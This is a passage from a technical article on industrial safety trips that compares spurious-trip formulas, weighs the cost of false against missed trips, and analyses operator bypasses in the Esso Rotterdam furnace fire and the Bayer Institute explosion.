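If diagnostics report the fault, the designer can decide in advance which of these groups remains. If the logic solver counts the faulty channel as a vote to trip, the plant runs on 1oo2 and is exposed to false trips until the repair. If the logic solver ignores the channel, the plant runs on 2oo2 and is exposed to missed trips. A technician who bypasses a sensor to work on it also leaves the plant on 2oo2, whether or not anyone realizes it.

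If the repair takes 24 hours, either choice does little harm. In the 1oo2 state, the chance of a false trip in that time is about 0.0002. The complete 2oo3 group also needs repairs to be roughly that fast to keep its false trip rate low. Hauge and colleagues found that plants usually corrected detected dangerous faults within a few days, but sometimes took several weeks. If every sensor that falsely read high stayed in service for four weeks, the group's false trip rate would rise from 0.0018 to about 0.0023 a year.

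A false high reading is worse if nobody notices it. With a single sensor, such a failure is obvious because it shuts the plant down, but in a 2oo3 group it has no visible effect. Ye treats all these failures as revealed because he believes that diagnostics and routine inspections find most of them. If they were found only at the yearly proof test, his formulas would give about 0.005 false trips a year, nearly three times the earlier figure. An alarm that compares the three readings and reports any that differs from the others would keep these failures from going unnoticed.

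A dangerous failure that the logic solver does not detect also leaves the group at 2oo2. The PFD formula already includes this, but the average of 0.00072 combines many intervals in which all three sensors work with a few in which one has silently failed. The chance of missing a demand is much higher in those few intervals.

### Where the calculation methods disagree

The three methods that Lundteigen and Rausand compare give different false-trip rates for voting groups as well as for single channels. The following table shows false trips per year for the sensor in the worked example, using the formulas from Rausand's textbook, the PDS method and the International Society of Automation's technical report ISA-TR84.00.02. All the calculations add 4.4 detected dangerous failures per million hours and use a β of 5%.

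| Voting | Textbook | PDS method | ISA-TR84.00.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.074 | 0.035 | 0.074 |
| 1oo2 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.151 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0037 | 0.0035 | 0.0037 |
| 2oo4 | 0.0037 | 0.0049 | 0.0037 |

As with a single channel, most of the disagreement comes from detected faults, which the PDS method leaves out. In the ISA formulas, every detected fault counts as a vote to trip, so in a 1oo2 group a fault in either sensor shuts the plant down. In the textbook, a detected fault leads to a trip only when too few healthy channels remain to carry out the function. A 1oo2 group can work with one healthy sensor, so the plant trips only if both are faulty. A single sensor has no spare, which is why the textbook unexpectedly gives 1oo1 slightly more false trips than 1oo2. An engineer who uses a formula for a system configured differently from what the formula assumes can be wrong by a factor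 of two.

The methods give similar results for 2oo3 partly by coincidence. The textbook and ISA formulas include detected faults and use the simple beta model, while the PDS method excludes detected faults but doubles β. With fewer detected faults, the results would differ more.

The formulas also differ slightly in how they treat a common cause in a 1oo2 group. Ye uses 2λ and ISA uses (2+β)λ. For false readings, the textbook uses (2−β)λ, because a single cause that affects both sensors produces one trip, not two. At a β of 5%, these choices change the result by a few per cent. Ye also reports an error in ISA's formula for 2oo4, which does not treat the group as 3oo4 for avoiding false trips. In the worked example, the affected term makes up about 2% of the total, so the error would rarely change a decision.

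*Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) proposes new formulas to address weaknesses in existing ones, based on a closer analysis of how failures spread through a system. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, advise using the results of such calculations to compare designs and follow trends, not as true values. For the example sensor, all three methods give a false trip rate for 2oo3 voting that is at least ten times lower than for a single sensor. They give different results for 1oo2 voting, where adding a second sensor either doubles the false trip rate or leaves it almost unchanged. To settle which is right, the engineer has to find out how the plant's logic solver responds to a detected fault.

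## What does a false trip cost, and how is it weighed against a missed one?

With two sensors, a designer can make either false trips or missed trips rarer, but not both, so the choice depends on the consequences of each error. These are hard to compare because a false trip mostly costs money, while a missed trip can also kill people.

### Lost production and other costs

A plant loses production from the moment the valves close until it is running normally again, and a fault that lasts seconds can take hours to recover from. In *Applying Process Safety Experiences and Lessons Learnt*, Ansari, Moonis and Sheikh (2021) estimate the downtime when a faulty level transmitter shuts down a small oil facility. They allow 15 minutes for the shutdown, 30 for deciding to restart and 150 for the restart, counting ten minutes for each valve or pump and half an hour for the compressor. They round the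 total to three hours, but allow five if the shutdown also releases the pressure in the vessels.

At 5,000 barrels a day and $60 a barrel, three hours of output is worth $37,500. The company can still sell the oil later, so Ansari and colleagues count only 25% to 75% of that value as a loss, or about $9,400 to $28,000 per trip. These figures are assumptions for a worked example, not records from a real plant.

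Other published figures are also assumptions, and they are much larger. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, part of a software manual, uses four hours at $100,000 an hour, or $400,000 per trip. Risknowlogy's *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* gives example cost bands from €100,000 to €50 million. Much of the spread comes from how much of the plant a trip stops and how valuable the plant's output is.

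Lost production is only part of the bill. The Petro Solutions' *What is the Spurious Trip?*, an online explainer, lists several other items:

- Heat exchangers and catalyst beds wear out sooner, because sudden changes of temperature make them expand or contract.
- Technicians have to clean out valves and pipes that the emergency discharge has fouled, and then prove that they still work.
- Engineers spend time investigating each trip, and may have to change the design or retrain staff.
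- Repeated flaring can lead to fines.

### When the false trip is itself dangerous

A false trip can also create a demand on another trip. The facility that Ansari and colleagues describe passes well fluids through two separators in turn. Gas from the second separator flows through a drum, which catches any remaining liquid, and on to the compressors. A single false reading at the drum can spread as follows:

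1. A level transmitter on the drum falsely reads high, and the trip closes the valve at the drum's inlet. This blocks the second separator's gas outlet.
2. The compressors lose their supply of gas and stop.
3. Gas builds up in the second separator. The valve that releases excess gas to the flare is too small for the full flow, so the pressure rises until a high-pressure trip closes the valve between the two separators.
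4. Liquid fills the first separator until a high-level trip closes its inlet, and all production stops.

The false trip has now caused two real demands. With a larger flare valve, the plant would have lost only the gas it burned. The second separator here can withstand the first one's operating pressure, so the harm is financial. With a weaker vessel, the false trip could start an accident. Suppose the false trip happened once in ten years, the high-pressure trip had a PFDavg of 0.005 and a relief valve failed on one demand in 100. The weaker vessel would rupture 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, which is the entire tolerable frequency in the earlier pipeline example. The PFDavg of the drum's own trip would not include this risk.

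An unplanned stop can also leave material in a dangerous state. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes a refinery where a storm cut the power while a coking drum was about 7% full. Power returned after two hours, but steam took another ten to restore. By then the tarry oil in the pipes had started to solidify, and operators could not inject steam into the drum by the normal route. A false trip that stopped the flow for as long could have had the same effect.

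EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) includes a similar case at a DuPont pesticide plant in Texas. During a shutdown in November 2014, a solid formed in a pipe and blocked it. Staff spent several days finding the blockage and clearing it with hot water. Toxic methyl mercaptan then escaped through the vent piping into a building and killed four workers.

### How often do accidents happen during start-up?

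Safety guidance often describes start-up as one of the most dangerous times in a plant's operation, but most of the numbers behind this are old. One of two figures in the CSB's digest of start-up and shutdown accidents is that incidents happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. That figure comes from a 1995 handbook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, which relied on an insurance broker's 1992 list of large property losses.

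The CSB's other figure is that 50% of incidents in refining happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. It comes from *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article in the magazine *Chemical Processing* by two ExxonMobil engineers about a method of hazard review. They write that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in such operations. If so, incidents are at least nine times as frequent per hour during these operations as during normal running. The engineers cite three 1998 articles by the consultant I. M. Duguid for this claim.

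Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, later extended his collection to 1,000 major incidents, 45% of which happened outside normal operation. That category includes maintenance and abnormal running as well as start-up, so the share for start-up alone must be smaller. LNS Research acknowledges in *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* that newer data to confirm the 50% figure is not readily available, although the industry generally accepts it. Ebrahim and Luna (2013), in *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures*, put the share at about 65% but give no source in their abstract.

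The clearest count of start-up losses comes from insurers. *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2017) reviewed 100 fires and explosions at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015. Jarvis and Goddard took losses above $50 million from a broker's database, identified the anonymous cases and classified each one from insurance reports and public sources. Start-up accounted for 19 of the 100, more than any other infrequent activity or upset. Eight of those 19 were failures of pipes, vessels or joints, where changing conditions exposed weaknesses that had gone unnoticed in steady running. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) extended the review to 140 losses, but the percentages it reports are from the earlier analysis.

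The share is lower among the CSB's own cases. CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005) reports that three of the 38 major incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998 occurred during the start-up of continuous equipment. Those three incidents killed 22 people.

This evidence applies less to false trips than it first seems to. Many start-ups follow planned maintenance, during which workers open equipment, replace parts and may leave a valve in the wrong position. A restart a few hours after a false trip comes without most of that work, though operators are also less prepared for it. Jarvis and Goddard link only two of their 100 losses to an equipment trip, and do not record whether either trip was false. EPA describes four start-up accidents and attributes none to a false trip. The CSB's digest includes an explosion at a Bayer plant that was restarting after a long outage to replace its control system.

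The main limitation of these sources is that they count accidents but not restarts. If 19 major losses occurred over a million start-ups, each start-up was fairly safe, but if they occurred over ten thousand, it was not. Without the number of restarts, nobody can calculate how much risk one more false trip adds.

### What a missed trip can cost

The losses that Jarvis and Goddard studied ranged from $50 million to $1.5 billion. These sums cover property damage and insured business interruption, but not clean-up, fines or liability for injuries. In 19 of the 100 cases, the reviewers judged that a safety-critical device had contributed by being out of service or failing when needed. This group is different from the 19 start-up losses, though the two may overlap. Duguid reports similar losses at nine British refineries, where five very large accidents over 18 years cost $600 million, an average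 of $120 million each. Some of the totals leave out lost profits.

Both samples contain only large accidents, so they reflect the cost of a missed trip when the other safeguards also fail. If a relief valve opens in time, the same missed trip may cost very little.

### Minimising the expected cost

One way to choose a voting arrangement is to add up the average yearly cost of both errors and pick the lowest total:

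yearly cost = STR × cost of a false trip + demand rate × PFD × cost of a missed trip

Take the four sensor groups from the previous section, with one demand every ten years. Suppose that a false trip costs $1 million and a missed one $100 million, and that no other layer of protection exists. For a single sensor, false trips cost 0.035 × $1 million, or $35,000 a year, and missed trips cost 0.1 × 0.0088 × $100 million, or $88,000. The results for all four, before the cost of hardware, are:

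| Voting | False trips, per year | Missed trips, per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | $35,000 | $88,000 | $123,000 |
| 1oo2 | $70,000 | $5,000 | $75,000 |
| 2oo2 | $2,000 | $175,000 | $177,000 |
| 2oo3 | $2,000 | $7,000 | $9,000 |

The 2oo3 group is by far the cheapest because it makes both errors rare. It saves about $114,000 a year compared with a single sensor. Ansari and colleagues estimate that the two extra transmitters cost $8,000, or $800 a year over ten years, excluding maintenance. Redundancy costs more for shutdown valves, which are much more expensive than transmitters. Cenosco points out that a single valve needs three more, in a 2oo4 arrangement, to tolerate both kinds of failure.

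If the designer can afford only two sensors, the ratio between the two costs decides the matter. Going from 1oo1 to 1oo2 adds 0.035 false trips a year and removes 0.1 × (0.0088 − 0.00053), or about 0.00082, missed trips a year. The second sensor therefore pays for itself only if

cost of a missed trip / cost of a false trip > 0.035 / 0.00082 ≈ 43

If a missed trip costs $100 million and a false trip costs $1 million, the ratio is 100, and adding a second sensor in a 1oo2 arrangement lowers the total cost. If a false trip cost $3 million, the ratio would be 33 and the second sensor would raise the total cost. The break-even ratio also depends on the demand rate. It falls to about 4 with one demand a year and rises to about 430 with one in a hundred years. For 1oo2 to have a lower total cost than 2oo3, a missed trip would have to cost about 3,700 times as much as a false one.

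Cenosco's calculator applies the same reasoning to false trips only. It compares the investment with the yearly saving after depreciation, testing and repairs, and treats extra sensors as justified if the return exceeds 15%. Its worked example wrongly gives 0.04 × 0.01 as 0.004 rather than 0.0004. With the correct figure, a 2oo2 pair saves $3,840 a year instead of $2,400.

### Fixing the SIL first

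Under IEC 61511, by contrast, the designer first works out how reliable the trip must be to keep the risk to people tolerable, and considers only designs that meet this requirement. Among those, the designer looks for one with few false trips. Ye describes safety as the primary objective of a trip and a low rate of false trips as an additional one. Cenosco also puts safety first, since the designer still has to check that a design meets the target PFD even if the calculator finds it justified.

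The two rules can give opposite answers. If a relief valve stops 99 out of 100 accidents that the trip misses, the average cost of a missed trip falls from $100 million to $1 million, ignoring the cost of the valve's discharge. In the pipeline example, the trip then needed a PFDavg of 0.005 or lower.

| Voting | Total cost per year with relief valve | PFD | Meets 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | $35,900 | 0.0088 | No |
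| 1oo2 | $70,100 | 0.00053 | Yes |
| 2oo2 | $3,500 | 0.0175 | No |
| 2oo3 | $1,800 | 0.00072 | Yes |

(The logic solver and valves also need a share of the 0.005, so the sensors must in fact do somewhat better.)

With two sensors, minimising the expected cost means choosing 2oo2, which costs a twentieth as much as 1oo2. But 2oo2 would allow 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.0175, or 1.75 × 10⁻⁵, ruptures a year, three and a half times the tolerable frequency. The SIL-first rule therefore excludes it, however much money it saves. The rule can also exclude every option. Without the relief valve, even the 2oo3 group would allow a rupture about once in 14,000 years, against a limit of once in 200,000, though it would still have the lowest expected cost.

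One reason to prefer the SIL-first rule where lives are at stake is that the expected-cost rule requires putting a price on deaths and weighing it against production. Another is that the company keeps the money it saves by avoiding false trips, while workers and neighbours bear much of the harm from a missed trip. A fixed limit prevents the company from reducing shutdowns by exposing these people to more than the tolerable risk.

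The SIL-first rule still needs the same uncertain estimates of the demand rate and the credit for other layers. It still requires a value judgement, now in the choice of tolerable frequency, but the company has to make that judgement before it knows how much money a weaker trip would save.

A compromise is to give safety extra weight in the cost calculation. Ansari and colleagues cite the British safety regulator, the HSE, for factors between 1 and 10 where deaths are possible. At a factor of 10, a company would accept a safety measure costing up to ten times its calculated benefit. Even with that factor, 2oo2 would still cost less in the relief valve example, with a total of about $19,000 a year compared with $71,000 for 1oo2.

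### What the SIL-first rule overlooks

The SIL-first rule treats false trips as a purely economic matter, and Cenosco justifies leaving safety out of its calculator on the ground that a false trip takes the process to a safe state. If closing the valve or restarting the plant can itself cause an accident, this is incomplete. A fuller estimate would be:

serious accidents per year = demand rate × PFD × q + STR × r

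Here q is the chance that the other layers also fail after a missed trip, and r is the chance that a false trip, including the restart, leads to an equally serious accident. The SIL covers only the first term.

With no other layer, q is 1, and adding a second sensor in 1oo2 voting makes the plant safer unless more than one false trip in 43 ends in a serious accident, which seems very unlikely. With the relief valve, q is 0.01 and the threshold falls to about one in 4,300. If restarts were more dangerous than that, 1oo2 would lead to more accidents than the single sensor, despite its much better PFD. 2oo3 has a higher PFD than 1oo2, but with the relief valve it is safer overall if more than one false trip in 370,000 leads to a serious accident.

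Since nobody has counted restarts, r is unknown for most plants. An engineer can estimate r for a specific hazard, such as the blocked separator, by treating the false closure as an initiating event in the layer-of-protection analysis of the upstream vessel. Lundteigen and Rausand note that ISO/TR 12489, a guide to reliability analysis for the petroleum industry, calls for balancing safety and production and confirming that balance by analysis.

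Fewer interruptions also mean that operators get less practice with emergencies and restarts. Clarke observes that, with better control and shutdown systems, they may work for years without experiencing either. A plant that halves its false trips may therefore reduce its restart risk by less than half. Clarke recommends testing operators on these procedures every year, ideally on a simulator.

### Spurious trip levels and plant-wide targets

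IEC 61511 calls for a maximum spurious trip rate but provides no scale, so the consultancy Risknowlogy has proposed one. Its spurious trip level (STL) mirrors the SIL, and each step up cuts the permitted probability of a false trip by a factor of ten. The more a false trip would cost, the higher the level a function needs. In Risknowlogy's example, level 1 applies to trips that cost €100,000 to €500,000 and level 6 to those that cost €20 million to €50 million. Unlike the SIL, the STL has no top level, and no standard defines it.

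A common scale would help a company state its requirements to suppliers, but the example bands are hard to justify on cost. From level 1 to level 6, the highest cost in the band rises by a factor of 100, while the permitted probability falls by a factor of 100,000. The company would therefore tolerate only a thousandth of the expected loss from its most expensive trips that it tolerates from its cheapest. Risknowlogy presents the bands as an illustration and lets each company set its own.

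Risknowlogy's *Spurious Trip Level (STL)*, an article promoting the idea, also argues that false trips are a safety risk because of the restarts that follow. It cites the accidents at Texas City in 2005, Milford Haven in 1994 and Flixborough in 1974 as evidence. The argument may be right, but these cases do not support it, because the article's accounts of them mention no false trip and it concedes that Flixborough was not directly tied to start-up.

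Kenexis doubts that numerical targets for false trips are worth the effort. A limit of one false trip in ten years for each function, for example, doesn't show how often the whole plant will stop. It also treats all functions alike. If a fired heater's fuel valve closes falsely, the entire plant may stop, but if its bleed valve opens falsely, the process keeps running.

A plant-wide target avoids the first problem, but Kenexis sees no good basis for choosing the number. A company might want less than one false shutdown between major overhauls, which are perhaps five years apart. A hazardous plant that needs many trips may not be able to meet that target. The 200 groups in the earlier example would miss it even with 2oo3 voting.

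Kenexis instead suggests asking, for each instrument, what would happen if it failed. If the failure would shut down the plant at a cost of more than about $500,000, the designer adds enough redundancy to tolerate one false signal, and otherwise adds none. Kenexis says that in its own reviews this has produced better designs than calculation, but it gives no data.

The method is quick, but a single threshold doesn't account for how often the instrument fails or what a spare costs. For the transmitter in the worked example, using three sensors instead of one avoids 0.033 false trips a year for about $800. The extra sensors are worth buying if a false trip costs more than about $24,000, or somewhat more with maintenance included. For a large shutdown valve, which needs three spares to tolerate both kinds of failure, the sensible threshold could be far above $500,000.

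## Why do operators bypass trips, and what has followed?

A bypass deliberately disables a trip, whether for a few minutes or permanently. Plants need some bypasses, for example to let a technician test a transmitter without shutting the process down. But a fully bypassed trip will not act when it is needed, whatever its safety integrity level (SIL).

Engineers often claim, as Ye does, that false trips lead operators to bypass the trips that produce them. If the claim is right, frequent false trips also cause missed trips, and a calculation that treats the two errors separately understates the harm. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In two accidents that investigators examined closely, at an Esso refinery and a Bayer pesticide plant, operators bypassed protection that had not failed. They did so because it hindered a start-up and bypassing it had become routine.

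### The claim and its evidence

Vaudrey and de Salis (2017), both process safety consultants, argue in *Functional Safety: Finding the right balance* that adding safety instrumented functions reduces a plant's risk only up to a point. Beyond that point, the extra functions bring more false trips, more alarms and more testing than the maintenance staff can keep up with. Once the interruptions are enough of a nuisance, someone bypasses a function, sometimes without the review that such a change should have, and the risk rises again. The curve they draw to show this, which has a minimum, is only a sketch.

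Vaudrey and de Salis's typical case is an explosion suppressor, which detects an explosion as it begins and smothers it. Staff disable it because it keeps going off without cause. The example fits the claim well, but it includes no named plant and no numbers.

The other example is a pump, which may have a trip that stops it when the pressure is low. The pressure is low before the pump starts, so operators have to override the trip for a while to start the pump. They may trust the instrument, which is reading correctly, but the trip makes no allowance for start-up.

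In *Visual Aid to Reduce Spurious Trips and Nuisance Alarms*, Ebrahim and Fisher also blame the number of trips. They argue that trips and alarms are added during hazard studies with little thought for how the plant will run, and that operators then cannot run it without bypassing a large number of them. Many of these bypasses stay on longer than necessary, and some may never be removed. While a trip is bypassed, the plant is no safer than if that trip did not exist.

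Testing the claim would require data on how often plants bypass their trips, for how long, and how many of the bypasses follow a false trip. Neither source includes these figures. Accident investigations are a poor substitute because they cover only the bypasses that ended badly, but they do record what the operators were trying to do. Operators may bypass a trip because false trips have made them distrust it, because it makes start-up impractical, or out of habit. These reasons can overlap, since a bypass first used to get through start-up easily becomes a habit.

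### The Esso furnace fire, 2017

On 21 August 2017, a tube split inside a furnace at ExxonMobil's refinery in Rotterdam. More than 109 tonnes of liquid, mainly toluene and xylenes, escaped and most of it burned, according to the Dutch prosecutors' statement of facts, *Feitenrelaas bij persbericht* (Openbaar Ministerie, 2023). Nobody was hurt.

The furnace heated liquid flowing through its tubes, and the flow kept the tubes from overheating by carrying the heat away. A low-flow trip therefore cut off the burner gas if the flow fell too low. Operators sometimes bypassed this trip to get the furnace started.

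The company had recognised the danger several years earlier. AIChE's *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), a safety bulletin that draws on the Dutch Safety Board's investigation, explains that the company had programmed timers to cancel such a bypass after five minutes of low flow. But it left the old bypass switches out in the plant, and these had no timer. Operators, who thought five minutes was too short, kept using the old switches without following the company's procedure for managing bypasses.

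The events of that evening took less than two hours. Most of the times below come from Human Factors Engineering's *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics?*, a commentary by two ergonomists on the public reports.

1. At 19:30, a short circuit in a compressor's power cable caused a dip in voltage, which stopped the fan of a boiler that recovered waste heat from the unit's six furnaces. Safety valves opened and sent the hot gas straight up the stack. The operators could find no reason for this.
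2. At 19:46, an operator managed to close the valves again. The pressure of the waste gas rose and tripped all six furnaces.
3. The panel operator and the shift team leader decided to restart the furnaces at once, so as not to lose the whole unit. The first three were back by 19:50. The furnace that later burned, F-1001, followed at 20:09.
4. At 20:15, a warning showed that F-1001's feed pump was overloaded, and at 20:25 the pump stopped. The low-flow trip shut the furnace down. A spare pump existed, but it was out for maintenance and the panel operator did not know this.
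5. The crew tried to restart the furnace, and the low-flow trip prevented it. At 20:29, they bypassed the trip at the local panel. The furnace was firing again by 20:30, with no liquid flowing through it.
6. At 21:22, the fire was detected.

*Xylene Column Reboiler Tube Rupture and Major Fire* (Marsh, 2022) gives the time of the pump failure as 20:05 instead of 20:25. The later time fits the other events better, because F-1001 restarted at 20:09 and the crew bypassed the low-flow trip at 20:29.

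Neither trip was false. The pressure of the waste gas had risen, and the flow through F-1001 had stopped. But the crew seem to have taken the second trip for a false one. According to Human Factors Engineering, ExxonMobil's report found that the operators assumed the flow meters were faulty. Human Factors Engineering asks why, and whether the same alarm had been false in the preceding weeks. The public reports do not answer this. If the alarm had been false before, the Esso fire would be partly a case of distrust after false alarms. Without that evidence, the motives in AIChE's account are better supported. It says that operators found the timed bypass inconvenient for starting the furnace and had got used to a switch without a timer.

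The crew also could not easily check their assumption. During the restart they received about 250 alarms every ten minutes, and at peak times more than 60 of these had the highest priority. The pump's overload warning had only the second-highest priority, and an operator who saw it may have expected the spare pump to take over.

A timed bypass started at 20:29 would have ended at about 20:34. The flow would still have been too low, so the trip would have cut off the burner gas about 48 minutes before anyone detected the fire. After the accident, the refinery's technical staff studied the timers and concluded that five minutes was enough to start the furnace, so the timer was less inconvenient than the operators who avoided it had believed.

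According to Marsh, the refinery had to demolish and rebuild all the furnaces, and the unit was out of service for about a year. The Openbaar Ministerie accused Esso of breaking the conditions of its environmental permit, which required staff to follow the company's own start-up instructions. Under those instructions, the crew should have found and fixed the cause of the pump failure and started the pump before lighting the furnace. They should not have used unauthorised bypasses.

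Marsh and AIChE disagree about bypassing trips during start-up. Marsh thinks plants should disable safety-critical trips only for maintenance or testing, "regardless of inconvenience". AIChE accepts that starting a process occasionally requires a bypass, and would limit how long it lasts. Marsh's rule is safer where a plant can follow it. But if a furnace or pump cannot start with its trip active, operators cannot follow the rule, and they will find their own way round the trip unless the company changes the design.

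### The Bayer explosion, 2008

The Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, made a pesticide called methomyl. A 4,500-gallon (about 17,000-litre) vessel called the residue treater broke down the methomyl left over in waste solvent, a reaction that gives off heat. To control the reaction, operators had to fill the vessel with clean solvent to a minimum level and heat it before feeding in the waste, so that the methomyl would break down as it arrived. If the solvent was cold, methomyl would build up and could later decompose all at once, and the operating procedure included a warning about this.

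Automatic interlocks enforced the sequence. An interlock here blocks a step until conditions are right, whereas an ordinary trip stops the process. One interlock kept the waste feed out until the solvent had reached the minimum temperature. Another kept it out unless liquid was circulating through the vessel to mix the contents.

CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes the August 2008 restart. It followed a long outage in which Bayer had installed a new control system and replaced the residue treater, so no false trip had led to the restart. The crew skipped filling the new treater with solvent and heating it. The board operators, who ran the unit from the control room, bypassed the temperature interlock, "as some operators were accustomed to doing". The programmers working on the new control system had also left the flow interlock in bypass.

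At about 4:00 on 28 August, a board operator opened the feed valve by hand, and waste flowed into the nearly empty vessel at about 1.5 gallons a minute. Because of a fault upstream, the waste contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual level of about 22%. Laboratory samples had already shown too much methomyl at an earlier stage, but the staff were busy with other problems and did not look at the results. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the feed had started.

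When an operator started the circulation pump at 18:14, the vessel's contents were at 60 to 65 °C, less than half the 135 °C at which methomyl decomposes dangerously. The temperature began to climb steadily at 18:38. Shortly after 22:21 it reached 141 °C and was rising by more than two degrees a minute. A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 22:25. The board operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to check it. At 22:33 the vessel exploded. One of the two men died at the scene and the other 41 days later. The fire burned for more than four hours, and the county's emergency director advised over 40,000 people to stay indoors.

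In its account of the start-up, CSB describes habit as the background to the temperature bypass. The habit probably arose because the vessel's heater reportedly struggled to bring the solvent up to the temperature the interlock required, which made the interlock an obstacle at every start-up. Operators could get past it by starting the feed early and letting the reaction supply the missing heat. That works as long as the feed is weak and someone is watching the temperature.

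The operators also had reasons to think the risk was low. They told investigators that, in their experience, the system held little methomyl so early in a start-up. When they opened a centrifuge upstream and found no methomyl crystals, some of them concluded that the unit had not made any. Like the Esso crew, they had an innocent explanation that was wrong, because the methomyl had stayed dissolved and was on its way to the residue treater.

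The plant was under some commercial pressure because its stocks of methomyl were running down while demand for the product made from it was rising. Management had set no deadline, and CSB found no order to hurry, but staff said they were looking forward to getting back to a normal routine.

The programmers' bypass had a different cause. Engineers commonly disable interlocks while they install and test a control system, and here nobody restored the flow interlock before the restart. No operator had to distrust it or find it inconvenient. This is an example of what Ebrahim and Fisher describe, a bypass that stays in place after it is no longer needed.

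Besides the bypasses, CSB lists poor training on the new control system, an inadequate safety review before start-up, and missing and misaligned valves as causes. But if the temperature interlock had been active, the feed could not have started into a cold vessel at 4:00, and the crew would have had to deal with the missing solvent before feeding.

### The inhibited alarm on Deepwater Horizon

The oil rig Deepwater Horizon, where a blowout killed 11 people in April 2010, at first seems a clearer case of people disabling protection because of false alarms. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal inquiry that July that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited". The fire and gas detectors still reported to a panel on the bridge, but someone there had to sound the alarm across the rig manually. Williams testified that the rig's leaders did not want false alarms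 to wake people at three in the morning.

Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed that this was done for convenience. It said the setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice, and that the crew monitored every detector from the bridge.

Williams attributes the change to false alarms, which partly supports the claim. But the case differs from the claim in two ways. The general alarm was a warning to the crew rather than a trip, because it did not itself take the well to a safe state. And the people who made the change may still have believed the detectors. They may have wanted to avoid waking more than a hundred people for nothing, and so given a person on the bridge the job of telling true alarms from false ones. That arrangement can be reasonable if the person decides quickly and correctly, but it replaces an automatic response with a human one, so the protection depends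 on how well the person performs when many detectors go off together.

### Experiments with unreliable warnings

Psychologists have tested part of the claim more directly by giving people warnings that are often wrong. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students carry out a tracking task while watching for system failures, with an automatic aid to warn them. The aid tended to give false alarms for some students and to miss failures for others.

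They measured compliance, which means acting when the warning sounds, and reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. Misses mainly affected reliance, because students who could not trust the system to warn them checked for themselves. False alarms reduced both, and they harmed overall performance more than misses did. This suggests that frequent spurious trips could make operators doubt the whole system, including its ability to act when needed.

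Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported in 1995 that about 90% of the participants in their experiment answered alarms roughly in proportion to how often the alarms were true. The rest answered either all of them or none. If half of all alarms are false, someone who responds in proportion and cannot tell true alarms from false will ignore about half of the true ones.

The effect does not always appear outside the laboratory. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of a possible collision, nearly half of them false. Control centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that got no response. But the study found no evidence that controllers in those centres ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly, and controllers had often begun to correct the problem before the alert sounded. A likely explanation is that they could see from the traffic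 whether a conflict was real. The Esso crew either had no such independent view of the flow through their furnace or did not find it among the alarms.

These studies measure whether people respond to a warning, but a trip acts without waiting for a response. An operator who distrusts a trip has to do something more deliberate than ignore a warning, such as turning a switch, and the trip stays bypassed until someone turns the switch back. The experiments therefore make it credible that false trips lead operators to distrust trips, but they do not show how often that distrust leads to a bypass.

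Operators can also weaken a trip by trusting it too much. Vaudrey and de Salis report that operators filling a tank often wait for the high-level trip to stop the flow, and cite the British safety regulator's finding that operators did this at Buncefield, an English fuel depot. The trip is then needed at every filling instead of once in ten years. For a trip as reliable as the simplified pipeline trip from the first section, being needed once in ten years leads to 0.0005 missed trips a year. If it has to stop every weekly filling, nearly every hidden failure leads to a missed trip within days, which makes about 0.01 missed trips a year. That is 20 times as many, even though the equipment is the same and nobody has bypassed it.

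### How much protection a bypass removes

Suppose that a trip spends a fraction b of its time in bypass, and that demands are equally likely at any moment. During the bypass it misses every demand. The rest of the time it misses a share equal to its PFD. Its effective PFD is therefore

effective PFD = b + (1 − b) × PFD

The 2oo3 sensor group in the earlier worked example had a PFD of 0.00072, which is in the SIL 3 range. If operators bypass it 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, its effective PFD rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00072, or about 0.011. That is in the SIL 1 range, two levels lower, and nearly all missed demands would occur during the bypass.

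The next table gives the effective PFD of all four groups from that example.

| Voting | No bypass | 9 hours a year (0.1%) | 88 hours a year (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.0088 | 0.0098 | 0.019 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00053 | 0.0015 | 0.011 |
| 2oo2 | 0.0175 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| 2oo3 | 0.00072 | 0.0017 | 0.011 |

Bypassing does the most damage to the most reliable trips. With 88 hours of bypass a year, the 1oo2 group misses more than half as many demands as a single sensor, compared with one-sixteenth as many without bypassing, so most of the benefit of the second sensor is lost.

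The formula also shows how long a trip can be bypassed before it misses its target. The 2oo3 group stays below 0.001, the upper limit of SIL 3, only if its bypasses total less than about two and a half hours a year. The limit for staying within SIL 2 is about 81 hours. The simplified pipeline trip can't be bypassed at all without missing its requirement, because its PFDavg of 0.005 only just met it. If it were bypassed 1% of the time, it would miss about 1.5% of demands, and ruptures would be three times as frequent as the company tolerates.

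Bypasses are less serious in two cases. Only hours in which a demand could occur count, so a bypass while the unit stands empty does no harm as long as someone removes it before the restart. If a technician bypasses just one of the three sensors for 88 hours a year, the remaining 2oo2 group still gives some protection, and the overall PFD rises only to about 0.0009, still in the SIL 3 range.

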